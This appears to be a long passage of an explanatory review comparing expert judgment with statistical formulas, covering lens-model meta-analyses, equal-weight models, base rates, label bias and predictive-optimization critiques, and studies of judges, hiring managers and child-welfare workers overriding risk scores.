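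Bad weights reduced accuracy more than noise did. Making the typical clinician consistent raises the correlation from .28 to .31, and replacing the clinician's weights with the best ones raises it to .46. The same pattern appears in the largest review of lens model studies, *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which covers 259 tasks and about 320,000 judgments. (The abstract of the 2008 journal version gives 249 tasks.) On average, people's judgments correlated .55 with the outcome, models of those people would have reached .64, and the best weighted sums reached .79. The .79 is somewhat inflated because researchers often fit the sums to the same cases they score them on, but the remaining gap is still large.

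Average $C$ in that review was only .05, but it was .17 in the tasks that used experts, against .03 for novices. Experts do seem to know things that the weighted sums leave out, so Dawes and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the part of a judgment no weighted sum can reproduce is consistently unrelated to accuracy. Still, .17 is only about half of what the expert in the worked example would need to beat the model.

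The models' advantage was smaller when people had some expertise or a chance to learn the task, when the cues overlapped, and when people had to find or assess the cues themselves. Most professional work has several of these features, but 208 of the 259 tasks were laboratory experiments. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) therefore reviewed only 52 tasks, which resembled real decisions and gave people no feedback during the study. Models of the judges improved the correlation by .07 on average. The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, too small to distinguish from zero in the experts' case.

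When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the data for measurement error, the gain for experts rose to .22, slightly above the gain for novices. The two analyses used different samples, so it isn't settled whether experts gain less than novices. The uncorrected figure is probably the better guide for an institution, which has to work with imperfect records.

In some tasks the models had no advantage. Four of the 52 tasks came from a study of forecasters predicting temperature and rainfall, and in all four the gain rounded to .00. Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, so their judgments probably had little noise left to remove. In another study, clinicians estimated patients' IQ from inkblot tests, and they outperformed the models of their judgments by about .15. The clinicians may have had insight that the models missed, although with ten cues and only 30 profiles,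 the models' weights can't have been very reliable.

A model of an expert also doesn't help if the expert's weights are badly wrong. In Einhorn's study, for example, pathologists' overall ratings of biopsy slides barely predicted survival. Modeling the pathologists changed the correlation by −.01, according to Kaufmann and Wittmann's table.

The Pennsylvania parole interviewers seem to have had the same problem. Dawes and colleagues report that none of their ratings correlated more than .06 with how parolees behaved, while the three recorded facts together reached .22. If $C$ was zero, $G \times R_s$ was at most about .06/.22, or .27. With a typical consistency of .80, $G$ would be about .34, and a perfectly consistent model of the interviewers would have reached less than .08. This calculation is rough because the interviewers had more facts than the three in the formula, but it suggests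 that they mostly needed different weights and that more consistency alone would have helped little.

### Why crude weights are enough

A good formula usually doesn't need very precise weights, even though bad ones can do a lot of harm. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes (1979) called a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are the best ones for predicting the outcome, and "improper" if they are chosen some other way, such as by intuition, by modeling a person's judgments, or by making them all equal. He presented evidence that even improper sums predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does, and discussed using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police.

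A made-up parole example shows why the exact weights matter little. Suppose a clerk scores each prisoner from 0 to 4 on convictions, violations of prison rules and type of offense, with higher scores meaning more risk, and the best weights are 3, 2 and 1.

| Prisoner | Convictions | Violations | Offense | Best weights (3, 2, 1) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 11 |
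| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The two columns of totals correlate at .98. Only D and E swap ranks, and a board that held the three riskiest prisoners would hold the same three using either column.

In general, the accuracy of any weighted sum of the cues is its correlation with the best sum, multiplied by $R_e$. That correlation is the $G$ of the lens model. If the three facts vary equally and are unrelated to one another, then for equal weights

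$$G = \frac{3+2+1}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{3^2+2^2+1^2}} = 0.93.$$

Equal weights would therefore keep 93% of the achievable accuracy. The expert in the earlier example, with $G = 0.90$ and $R_s = 0.75$, keeps 68%. Weights of 1, 2 and 3, which put the facts in reverse order of importance, would still keep 71%.

Real cues usually overlap, which makes the weights matter even less. A prisoner with many convictions is also more likely to have broken prison rules, so a formula that gives too little weight to one cue recovers some of the information from the other. If each pair of cues correlates at .3, equal weights keep 97% of the accuracy and the backward weights keep 86%.

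This also changes how to interpret the experiments on models of experts. Dawes and colleagues point out that any two weighted sums tend to correlate highly if their weights have the same signs. The average $G$ of .81 in Karelaia and Hogarth may therefore mean only that people knew whether each cue raised or lowered the predicted outcome. Grove and Meehl cite research in which randomly chosen weights did as well as weights taken from models of clinicians. If that holds generally, the models of experts succeeded mainly because they added up sensible cues consistently, and the experts' judgment of how much each cue matters contributed little.

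Weights estimated from data still did best in the 136 studies. One likely reason is that a raw score with a wide range dominates a plain sum, so it helps to put the cues on a common scale first. Losing 7% of the accuracy also matters more when the formula is very accurate. Equal weights are most attractive when there are few past cases, because weights estimated from a small sample partly reflect chance. They also suit an institution borrowing a formula from elsewhere. According to Grove and Meehl, when the best weights for two populations differ a lot, an unweighted sum will usually do better in one population than weights taken from the other.

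### Base rates, extreme forecasts and missing feedback

Correlations don't capture every error. If an expert's risk estimates are all 20 points too high, their correlation with outcomes is unchanged, but a board that holds everyone rated above 20% will hold far too many people. In their 2000 report, Grove and colleagues listed two mistakes that can have this effect: neglecting base rates and ignoring regression toward the mean.

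A base rate is how common an outcome is in the whole group, such as the 25% of Pennsylvania's parolees who failed in the first year. Suppose that 60% of those who fail had seemed evasive in the interview, compared with 30% of those who succeed. Evasiveness is then a real warning sign, but the chance that an evasive prisoner fails is only

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.60}{0.25 \times 0.60 + 0.75 \times 0.30} = 40\%.$$

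An interviewer who predicts that someone will fail because he resembles people who failed will be wrong more often than right. For a rarer outcome, such as a violent crime with a base rate of 5%, an equally strong sign would raise the risk only to about 10%. Mata (2026) notes in *Evidence-based decision making* that a formula fitted to past cases takes the base rate into account automatically.

Regression toward the mean is the tendency of cases that look extreme on one measure to be less extreme on another. Sarbin's equation for male students correlated .45 with their grades. If a student scores two standard deviations above average on such an equation, the best forecast is grades only $0.45 \times 2 = 0.9$ standard deviations above average. People tend to make the forecast as extreme as the evidence, so they expect too much of impressive applicants and too little of weak ones. A fitted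 equation shrinks its forecasts toward the average by the right amount for the cases it was fitted to.

Experts could correct these mistakes if they learned whether their predictions were right, but many never do. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their diagnoses against their clients' lives years later, or keep records so that they don't remember their predictions as better than they were. A parole board can't learn how the prisoners it kept in prison would have behaved if released. This lack of feedback may be why experience helps so little. Mata cites one meta-analysis in which more experienced clinicians were only slightly more accurate (by about 0.15 standard deviations), and another in which clinicians' confidence accounted for about 2% of the variation in their accuracy.

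More feedback is not always the solution, however. Grove and Meehl describe an experiment in which people judged 861 MMPI profiles and learned the right answer immediately after each one. They still did much worse than a simple equally weighted formula. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that learning the outcome of each judgment improved performance, after adjusting for other differences between the studies, but information about how the cues relate to the outcome did help.

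The likely reason is that a single outcome is weak evidence when luck plays a large part. If a parole board estimates a prisoner's risk of failure at 15% and the prisoner succeeds after release, that outcome fits a true risk of 5% or 30% almost as well. The board would learn more from a table of failure rates by number of convictions than from years of hearing about individual cases. Quick feedback may be enough in a field as regular as weather forecasting, but parole is much less predictable.

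### What experts still contribute

Equal weights work only if someone has picked useful cues and knows whether each one should raise or lower the score. In the parole example, suppose the designer mistakenly treats a serious offense as a sign of low risk and subtracts that score. If the facts are unrelated, $G$ falls from 0.93 to 0.62, although offense type was the least important of the three. If the designer subtracts the score for convictions instead, $G$ falls to zero and the formula is useless. Getting a direction wrong is therefore far worse than getting a weight wrong. Experts are usually good at knowing the directions, which is what Burgess relied on them for.

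Experts also find and interpret the cues. In Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks with more than three cues, the average correlation between people's judgments and the outcomes was .62 when people had to identify or assess the cues themselves, and .46 when the researchers supplied the values. The tasks differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that finding the cues made people more accurate. But when tasks with any number of cues were included, $C$ was also higher where people found their own cues (.13 against .03), which suggests they used information the researchers had left out.

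Dawes and colleagues think such information belongs in the formula. If interviewers believe their overall impression of a prisoner matters, they can record it as a number, and a statistician can check whether it improves the predictions. Grove and Meehl similarly suggest recording the facts that clinicians cite for and against a decision in case conferences and using them to build a formula. Checking the interviewers' impressions would have been useful in Pennsylvania. Among parolees convicted of new offenses, the interviewers' ratings of assaultive potential correlated .27 with the seriousness of the new crime, while past heroin use, recorded as yes or no, correlated .45.

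## What the contest takes for granted

To compare an expert with a formula, someone must first decide which facts to record, which outcome to predict and how to score the predictions. Recht argues that these choices nearly determine the result. On Recht's reading, Meehl asked only about problems with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a parolee reoffends. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. The facts also had to be machine-readable, and each predictor's score was an average over many cases. Recht shows that under these conditions the best predictor is always a statistical rule.

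### The best prediction for each group

Sort people into groups so that everyone in a group has the same recorded data, $x$. One group might be all the prisoners with two convictions, no recent rule violations and a property offense. A rule that uses only the recorded data can't tell the members of a group apart, so it must make the same prediction, $p$, for all of them. Let $q_x$ be the share of the group that goes on to reoffend. Let $S(p,1)$ be the score that the prediction earns for a person who reoffends, and $S(p,0)$ the score for a person who doesn't. The average score in the group is then

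$$q_x\,S(p,1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p,0).$$

The overall score is the average of these group scores, weighted by group size. The prediction for one group doesn't affect the others' scores, so we can find the best $p$ for each group separately. For a given scoring rule, the best $p$ depends only on $q_x$, the group's outcome rate.

Suppose that 70 of the 100 people in a group reoffend, and that each correct answer earns one point. Answering "yes" for everyone scores 70. A forecaster who matches the rate by saying "yes" for a random 70 people will be right about roughly 49 of the reoffenders and 9 of the others, for a total of 58. If forecasters give probabilities instead, a common penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not). Saying 70% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible when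 everyone gets the same probability, while saying 90% gives 0.25.

An expert can beat the best rule only by using information outside the recorded data. Suppose 60 of the 100 seemed evasive in the interview, and 54 of those 60 reoffend, compared with 16 of the other 40. An interviewer who predicts that the evasive ones will reoffend and the rest won't gets 54 + 24 = 78 right. If evasiveness had nothing to do with reoffending, the same policy would get about 54 right. If a clerk had recorded evasiveness, the best rule would also get 78 right.

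Real formulas are easier to beat than the best rule, because their makers have to estimate the rates. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow more than two million combinations, and he had 3,000 parolees, so he couldn't look up a rate for each combination. He added up points instead, which assumes that people with the same total are about equally risky. Where an assumption like that is badly wrong, an expert could do better with the same data. The derivation shows that no one can beat the best mechanical rule on the recorded data, but any particular formula may fall well short of that rule.

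### Whether the game is rigged

Recht calls the comparison "a rigged game", in which statistical rules win almost by definition. His term for this is metrical determinism, meaning that how we choose to score predictions determines the best way to make them.

The derivation can't explain the studies by itself, however. It assumes that both sides have the same data, but in most of the 136 studies the experts had more. They could have won by using the extra facts well, so it is an empirical finding that they were clearly ahead in only eight.

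Scoring by the average also seems fairer than the word "rigged" suggests. An expert who claims to be good at spotting exceptions is claiming to be right more often than the formula in those cases, and that is still a claim about an average, only over a smaller set. Recht quotes Meehl's answer that once such an expert makes a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially". A patient choosing between two diagnosticians can't know in advance whether their case will be one of the mistakes, so if the mistakes are equally serious, the patient should choose whoever makes fewer.

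Recht makes a stronger point about what the score leaves out. Doctors and judges often consider benefits that actuarial evaluations don't capture. If a judge releases a defendant partly so that he can look after a sick child, and the defendant then misses a court date, a study will count the release as an error and omit the benefit to the child. But this is an objection to the choice of outcome. Researchers could average a score that included such benefits if anyone recorded them.

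The people affected also don't always want accuracy. A patient usually wants a correct diagnosis, but a prisoner wants to go home and would prefer a decision-maker who errs toward release. A parole authority should want its predictions to be right as often as possible, but we can't defend that standard by saying that every prisoner would choose it.

### The unique individual

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to the whole approach in 1942, writing that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial". Meehl's book quotes the passage. Suppose that 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport thought it a fallacy to conclude that any particular one of them has an 80% chance of reoffending. He argued that the delinquent's chance is either 100% or zero, and that anyone who knew all the causes in his life could say which.

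In 1952 the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave the standard reply to the objection that each patient is too unusual for statistics to apply. If that were true, past patients would be no guide for the clinician either. Doctors choose a treatment because of what they have seen happen before, whether in three cases or in twenty, so on Hill's view a doctor who relies on experience is already reasoning from other people's outcomes, but from fewer of them and without a written count.

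Grove and Meehl add two examples. In the first, a patient asks how often an operation works and how many people die from it, and the doctor replies that the patient is an individual and shouldn't want to be a statistic. Nobody would accept that answer. In the second, a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two six-chambered revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other five. There is no series of games to average over, but anyone who wants to live will take the revolver with one bullet.

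The revolvers are also a reply to Allport's point about certainty. Once the cylinder stops spinning, the bullet is either in line with the barrel or not, so the outcome is as fixed as Allport thought the delinquent's future was. The prisoner still doesn't know where the bullet is, so the odds are the best guide available. An interviewer doesn't have full knowledge of the causes either, though Allport would be right to prefer it.

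### Which group a person belongs to

The revolver example is easy because counting the chambers settles the odds. But a person belongs to many groups at once, and the outcome rate can differ between groups while being correct for each. Statisticians call the group from which they take a rate the reference class. Grove and Meehl consider choosing one a real problem, and illustrate it with Meehl's own risk of dying within a year. One could start from the rate for white men aged 75. It rises if we add that he has a damaged heart valve, falls if we add that he isn't overweight, walks five miles a day and has quit smoking, and rises again if we add that part of his heart muscle is enlarged.

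Suppose that a parole board releases anyone with a risk below 20%, and that a prisoner belongs to all three of these made-up groups:

| Group | People | Failed on parole | Rate | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property offenders | 900 | 162 | 18% | 16–21% |
| Property offenders with a recent rule violation | 60 | 16 | 27% | 17–39% |
| Property offenders with a recent rule violation and a job waiting | 10 | 1 | 10% | 2–40% |

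The board would release the prisoner on the rate in the first row, hold him on the rate in the second and release him on the rate in the third. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest group large enough to give a stable rate. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory as it stands, because stability is a matter of degree and the rule doesn't specify how much is enough. Groups also shrink quickly as they narrow, since ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups.

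In practice, one can try several groupings on past cases and keep the one that best predicts outcomes in new cases. A points score is also a compromise, because it estimates the effect of a rule violation from everyone who has one instead of from ten people. These methods find a rule that works well across many prisoners, but they don't show that 18%, 27% or 10% is this prisoner's true risk. A board that tells him "your risk is 18%" leaves out that someone chose the group used to calculate it. Experts also choose a group, usually without noticing. An interviewer who says that a prisoner reminds her of others who failed has picked a reference class, but nobody can check who was in it.

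### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Recht's derivation finds the best rule for predicting whatever outcome someone recorded. A parole board wants to prevent crime, but the records show only arrests and convictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) criticizes systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about them, and this kind of mismatch is one of its main objections. Its hiring examples include employers who want good workers but predict sales figures, whether a flight attendant stays for a year, or how clients rate a tutor. Another example is ImpactPro, a product that selects patients for an extra-care program. It predicts health care costs as a stand-in for medical need, so a sick person who has trouble getting to a doctor can look healthy.

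A bad stand-in for the outcome can make the less useful predictor look more accurate. Suppose that 40% of parolees reoffend in each of two neighborhoods, but police catch 75% of the reoffenders in one and 25% in the other. The rearrest rates will be 30% and 10%. A formula fitted to rearrests will rate people from the first neighborhood as three times as risky, and a board that uses it to hold anyone whose risk is above 20% will hold everyone from the first neighborhood and release everyone from the second. A study that measured accuracy by rearrests would rate this formula above an expert who correctly treated the two neighborhoods alike.

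More data doesn't solve this problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a common view that developers should use all the data they can get, because an algorithm will discard whatever doesn't help. In the example, a person's neighborhood does help predict rearrest, so the algorithm would keep it, and the estimates of who is dangerous would get worse.

How much this matters depends on the field. Sarbin's counselors and his equation predicted grades, which were what the college wanted to know, and survival after a biopsy can be measured directly. Crime is harder to measure. The 2025 review by Viljoen and colleagues found that the advantage of risk tools didn't depend on how researchers measured offending, which is somewhat reassuring, but all the measures could share the same error. A judge who knows how heavily police patrol a neighborhood could give less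 weight to an arrest there, but a study scored on rearrests can't show whether judges do this well. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) therefore want developers to answer written questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

The records often cover only some of the people a formula will judge. Burgess tested his score on people Illinois had paroled, so he couldn't learn how it would have done on those the parole board kept in prison. Lenders likewise see defaults only among people who got a loan, and employers see job performance only among people they hired.

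This can hide the kind of information that lets an expert beat a formula. Imagine 100 defendants with identical files who are awaiting trial. At the hearing, 40 of them threaten a witness, and the judge jails them. Half of them would have committed a crime if released. The judge releases the other 60, and 6 of them commit a crime. The records show a crime rate of 10% for this kind of file because they cover only the defendants who were released, but the rate would be 26% if all 100 were released. If a court replaced the judge with a formula fitted to the records, it would release everyone and get 26 crimes instead of 6.

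Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed this problem for bail decisions. One of their methods relied on cases being assigned to judges almost at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In a hypothetical example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. We know how the 90 behaved after release, so an algorithm can pick the 10 riskiest of them to jail, and we can count the crimes committed by the other 80. We can then compare that count with the crimes committed by the 80 whom the strict judges released, without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

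In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Violent crime also fell, and the researchers found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. The last two results matter because the judges might have cared more about violence or racial fairness than about overall crime. In that case, an algorithm that predicted only general crime could have looked better than it was.

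This is strong evidence that judges misjudged risk, stronger than a simple comparison based on released defendants would be. But comparing lenient and strict judges can only show whom a strict judge should have jailed instead. It gives no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, so any estimate of what would happen if a court released people like them needs a further assumption about how they would behave. The large figures also come from a simulation, not from a court that adopted the algorithm.

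Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state adopted an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. They also warn that such tools often arrive with other reforms, which makes the tools' effect hard to isolate. A fall in detention doesn't by itself show better predictions, since a court can release more people without predicting any better.

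### When the population changes

Anyone who uses a statistical rule assumes that the people it is applied to resemble the people whose records were used to build it. Recht notes that rules often lose accuracy quickly, which is why technology companies constantly retrain their systems. In medicine, however, some risk scores stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within a few years.

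A formula can also fail when it is used in a new place. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions, used 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool may still rank defendants there in roughly the right order, but a group it rates as a 20% risk may have a risk near 2%. A court that keeps the original threshold will jail many people who pose little risk.

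In other cases the ranking itself gets worse. In 2017 Epic, a health technology company, released a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a tool scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63. Liu and colleagues note that the tool in that study missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients. Epic later stopped selling the tool as a one-size-fits-all product.

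Sometimes the rule changes the population. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting a transplant, which would have given patients less reason to protect the kidney function they had left.

Grove and Meehl rightly point out that clinicians who reject a formula because it comes from elsewhere also trained elsewhere, on other patients and under teachers with different theories. Usually nobody has checked whether their judgment transfers. A formula is easy to check, since a clerk can tally its hits and misses, and after a few hundred cases the clinic will know whether it works there. Checking is harder when the outcome takes years to appear, as it does with loans. An expert does have the advantage of hearing some news early.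 A parole officer may learn about the closure of the town's main employer long before it affects any failure rate, though how far to trust the officer's guess about its effects is a separate question.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that these problems undermine a whole class of systems they call predictive optimization. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight important ones in detail, including COMPAS and ImpactPro. They found at least partial evidence of all seven of their objections in all eight. In a 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" and proposed that developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it. In the abstract of the published version, they argue that these systems fail on their own terms.

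Wang and colleagues' most important objection for Meehl's argument is that a good prediction may not identify a good action. Economists have pointed out that a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain, but Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem like this. A formula may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving to move to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her. In criminal justice, a higher bail amount can itself make reoffending more likely. The online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) makes a similar point about sentencing, crediting the legal scholar Sonja Starr. The risk that someone reoffends under current conditions is different from how that risk depends on the sentence they receive.

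Programs that act on predictions have mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, and an observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts, which suggested weak effects or none. Grove and Meehl are right that anyone who chooses an action relies on some prediction. But the person choosing needs to predict how each available action would turn out for the individual concerned, and most of the formulas in the comparison studies didn't estimate that.

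Some of the other objections are weaker arguments against formulas. Wang and colleagues cite Dressel and Farid's experiment, in which untrained people matched COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using two facts did nearly as well as COMPAS using 137. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got the same result for untrained people under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in all three other datasets they examined. Limited accuracy is therefore a reason to be modest about any prediction of crime, but it doesn't favor the judge over the formula.

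Poor stand-ins, missing outcomes and changing populations also affect experts as well as formulas. Wang and colleagues grant that human judgment is noisy, costly and often biased, and they don't claim that experts avoid these problems. They also accept that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand can be about as accurate as machine learning. For a parole authority, their argument therefore supports a short, published points score with an openly debated criterion at least as well as it supports leaving the prediction to an interviewer.

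## When a person should overrule the machine

### The broken leg

Meehl conceded in his 1954 book that a person should sometimes set a formula aside. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor broke a leg this morning. Anyone sensible will drop the 90% and predict a night at home. Researchers still call such situations broken-leg cases.

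A broken leg is a decisive reason to overrule the formula because it is rare, easy to see, strongly predictive and missing from the formula. A fact that lacks any of these properties is a much weaker reason.

To reverse a prediction made with probability $p$, a fact must be more than $p/(1-p)$ times as common among the exceptions as among the cases where the prediction holds. The professor's 90% chance of going to the movies means odds of 9 to 1, so the fact must be more than nine times as common among people who stay home as among people who go out. If broken legs are 100 times as common among people who stay home, the odds become 9 to 100, a chance of about 8%. If the doctor had said only that the professor looked tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay home, the odds would be 9 to 2, and the professor would still have an 82% chance of going. Evasiveness in the earlier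 parole example was only twice as common among prisoners who failed, so it could weaken a confident prediction but not reverse it.

The fact has to be plain to see because mistaken sightings of a rare thing easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one prisoner in 1,000 has a settled plan to attack a former partner. An interviewer spots every such plan but also wrongly suspects 2% of the other prisoners of having one. About 20 of every 21 prisoners the interviewer reports will have no plan. People often make this kind of mistake when they sense danger, but rarely when they see a plaster cast.

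The formula's makers left the fact out because it is rare, which gave them too few past cases to assign it a weight. If a missing fact is common, it is better to change the formula than to overrule it. The Intercept (2020) reported that Kentucky's pretrial tool treated people without a permanent address as likely to miss court. A local manager of the Bail Project, which helps defendants get out of jail, said that her homeless clients do return to court with the organization's help. A court could record whether a defendant has such help and check how much it affects attendance, so judges shouldn't have to remember it in each case.

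A person who overrules a formula because of a fact it already includes counts that fact twice. An interviewer who rejects a prisoner's favorable score because of a long record has usually added no new information, since the score already includes the convictions.

### The arithmetic of an override

When a prediction has only two possible answers, overriding it turns every right answer into a wrong one and every wrong answer into a right one. If a person overrides $n$ cases, and the machine was right in a share $q$ of them, the number of correct answers changes by

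$$n(1-q) - nq = n(1-2q).$$

This is positive only if $q$ is below one half, so overrides help only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

Suppose a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. An expert overrides it in 100 cases, 70 of which the rule had right. The expert corrects 30 errors and creates 70, so the number of correct answers falls to 760. The expert has some ability to spot the harder cases, since the rule was right in 70% of the overridden cases and 81% of the rest. But to improve on the rule, the expert has to find cases where it is usually wrong, not just less reliable.

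The test for overruling the machine is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another. It also changes when one kind of mistake is worse than another. If a parole board holds prisoners whose risk of failing on parole is above 20%, then holding a group that the rule would have released is an improvement by the board's own standard only if more than 20% of that group would have failed.

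Overriding also becomes harder as the machine improves. Suppose a reviewer overrides 80% of a machine's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Here is what happens to 1,000 cases, with rounded numbers:

| Right before review | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 160 | 40 | 920 |
| 940 | 48 | 47 | 941 |
| 990 | 8 | 50 | 948 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but review raises the number of correct answers by 120 in the first row and lowers it by 42 in the last. If the reviewer corrects a share $s$ of the machine's errors and changes a share $f$ of its right answers to wrong ones, review helps only when the machine's error rate is above $f/(s+f)$, which is about 6% here. A real reviewer's skill may change as the machine improves, because the remaining errors could be easier or harder to notice.

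### Bail judges

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish between facts recorded in the data, relevant facts that only the judge can see (such as remorse or a gang tattoo), and noise (such as the judge's fatigue). Judges who overrule a score because of unrecorded facts may improve on it, but those who respond to noise will do worse.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points score rated each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and the system recommended jail only for a 6. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have jailed. If judges had overridden the system only for rare, decisive facts that the score missed, they wouldn't have overridden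 it in more than half of the high-risk cases.

Some judges depart from the recommendations only because they want to release more people, which isn't a prediction error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 83 with the lowest scores would miss court or get arrested again. Some of those 83 had stayed in jail, so they estimated their behavior from judges who released nearly everyone with such scores. As in the earlier bail study, the court assigned cases almost at random.

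On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or only missed court dates, so a focus on preventing one of these doesn't explain why most judges did worse.

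The successful judges overrode the score about as often as their colleagues did for defendants with similar recorded facts. They had no more experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also did better than models that imitated their decisions using the facts in the score, while the weaker judges did worse than models of themselves. In lens-model terms, the successful judges' departures from the formula reflected real insight, while the others' were mostly noise. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, but this didn't reduce misconduct.

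Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show which six, so the court couldn't give only those judges the power to override. The judges also made most of their decisions from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The successful judges' advantage therefore probably didn't come from reading faces. Much of the information they used was in writing, so a statistician could test whether it belongs in the score.

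Other evidence is less favorable to the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who had no score. A related analysis found that the tool's recommendations would have been harsher than the judges' decisions and wrong more often. Whether overruling the tool does harm therefore depends on the tool as well as the judge.

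### Hiring managers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied overrides at 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. An online questionnaire rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked, and the researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one in the same pool was not hired. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires after the test was introduced. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

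The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half of the workers left within about 99 days, after the companies had paid for weeks of training. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed for 6% to 7% less time, even compared with hires by managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Introducing the test lengthened stays, but the gain was less than half as large at locations whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average.

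Hoffman and colleagues also came close to testing individual overrides. Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired in a later month, so the researchers could compare them with the lower-rated people the manager had hired first. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. If the managers had seen something special in the reds, the reds should have stayed at least as long as the applicants who were passed over.

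Managers who made many exceptions don't seem to have been choosing productive workers over loyal ones, because their hires' output per hour was no higher, though the researchers had this measure for only about a quarter of hires. A more serious weakness is that the data don't include job offers. A manager whose green applicants all declined would look like one who ignored the test. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely to have happened. The result is still an average over many exceptions, so some managers may have had good reasons for theirs.

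### When the machine has the wrong facts

People do better at noticing when a machine's data are wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each call from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some facts, so the tool displayed wrong scores.

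De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, since the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the tool had understated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

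Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly required an investigation, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all calls where the tool required one. Their caution may have been reasonable, since missing an abused child is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

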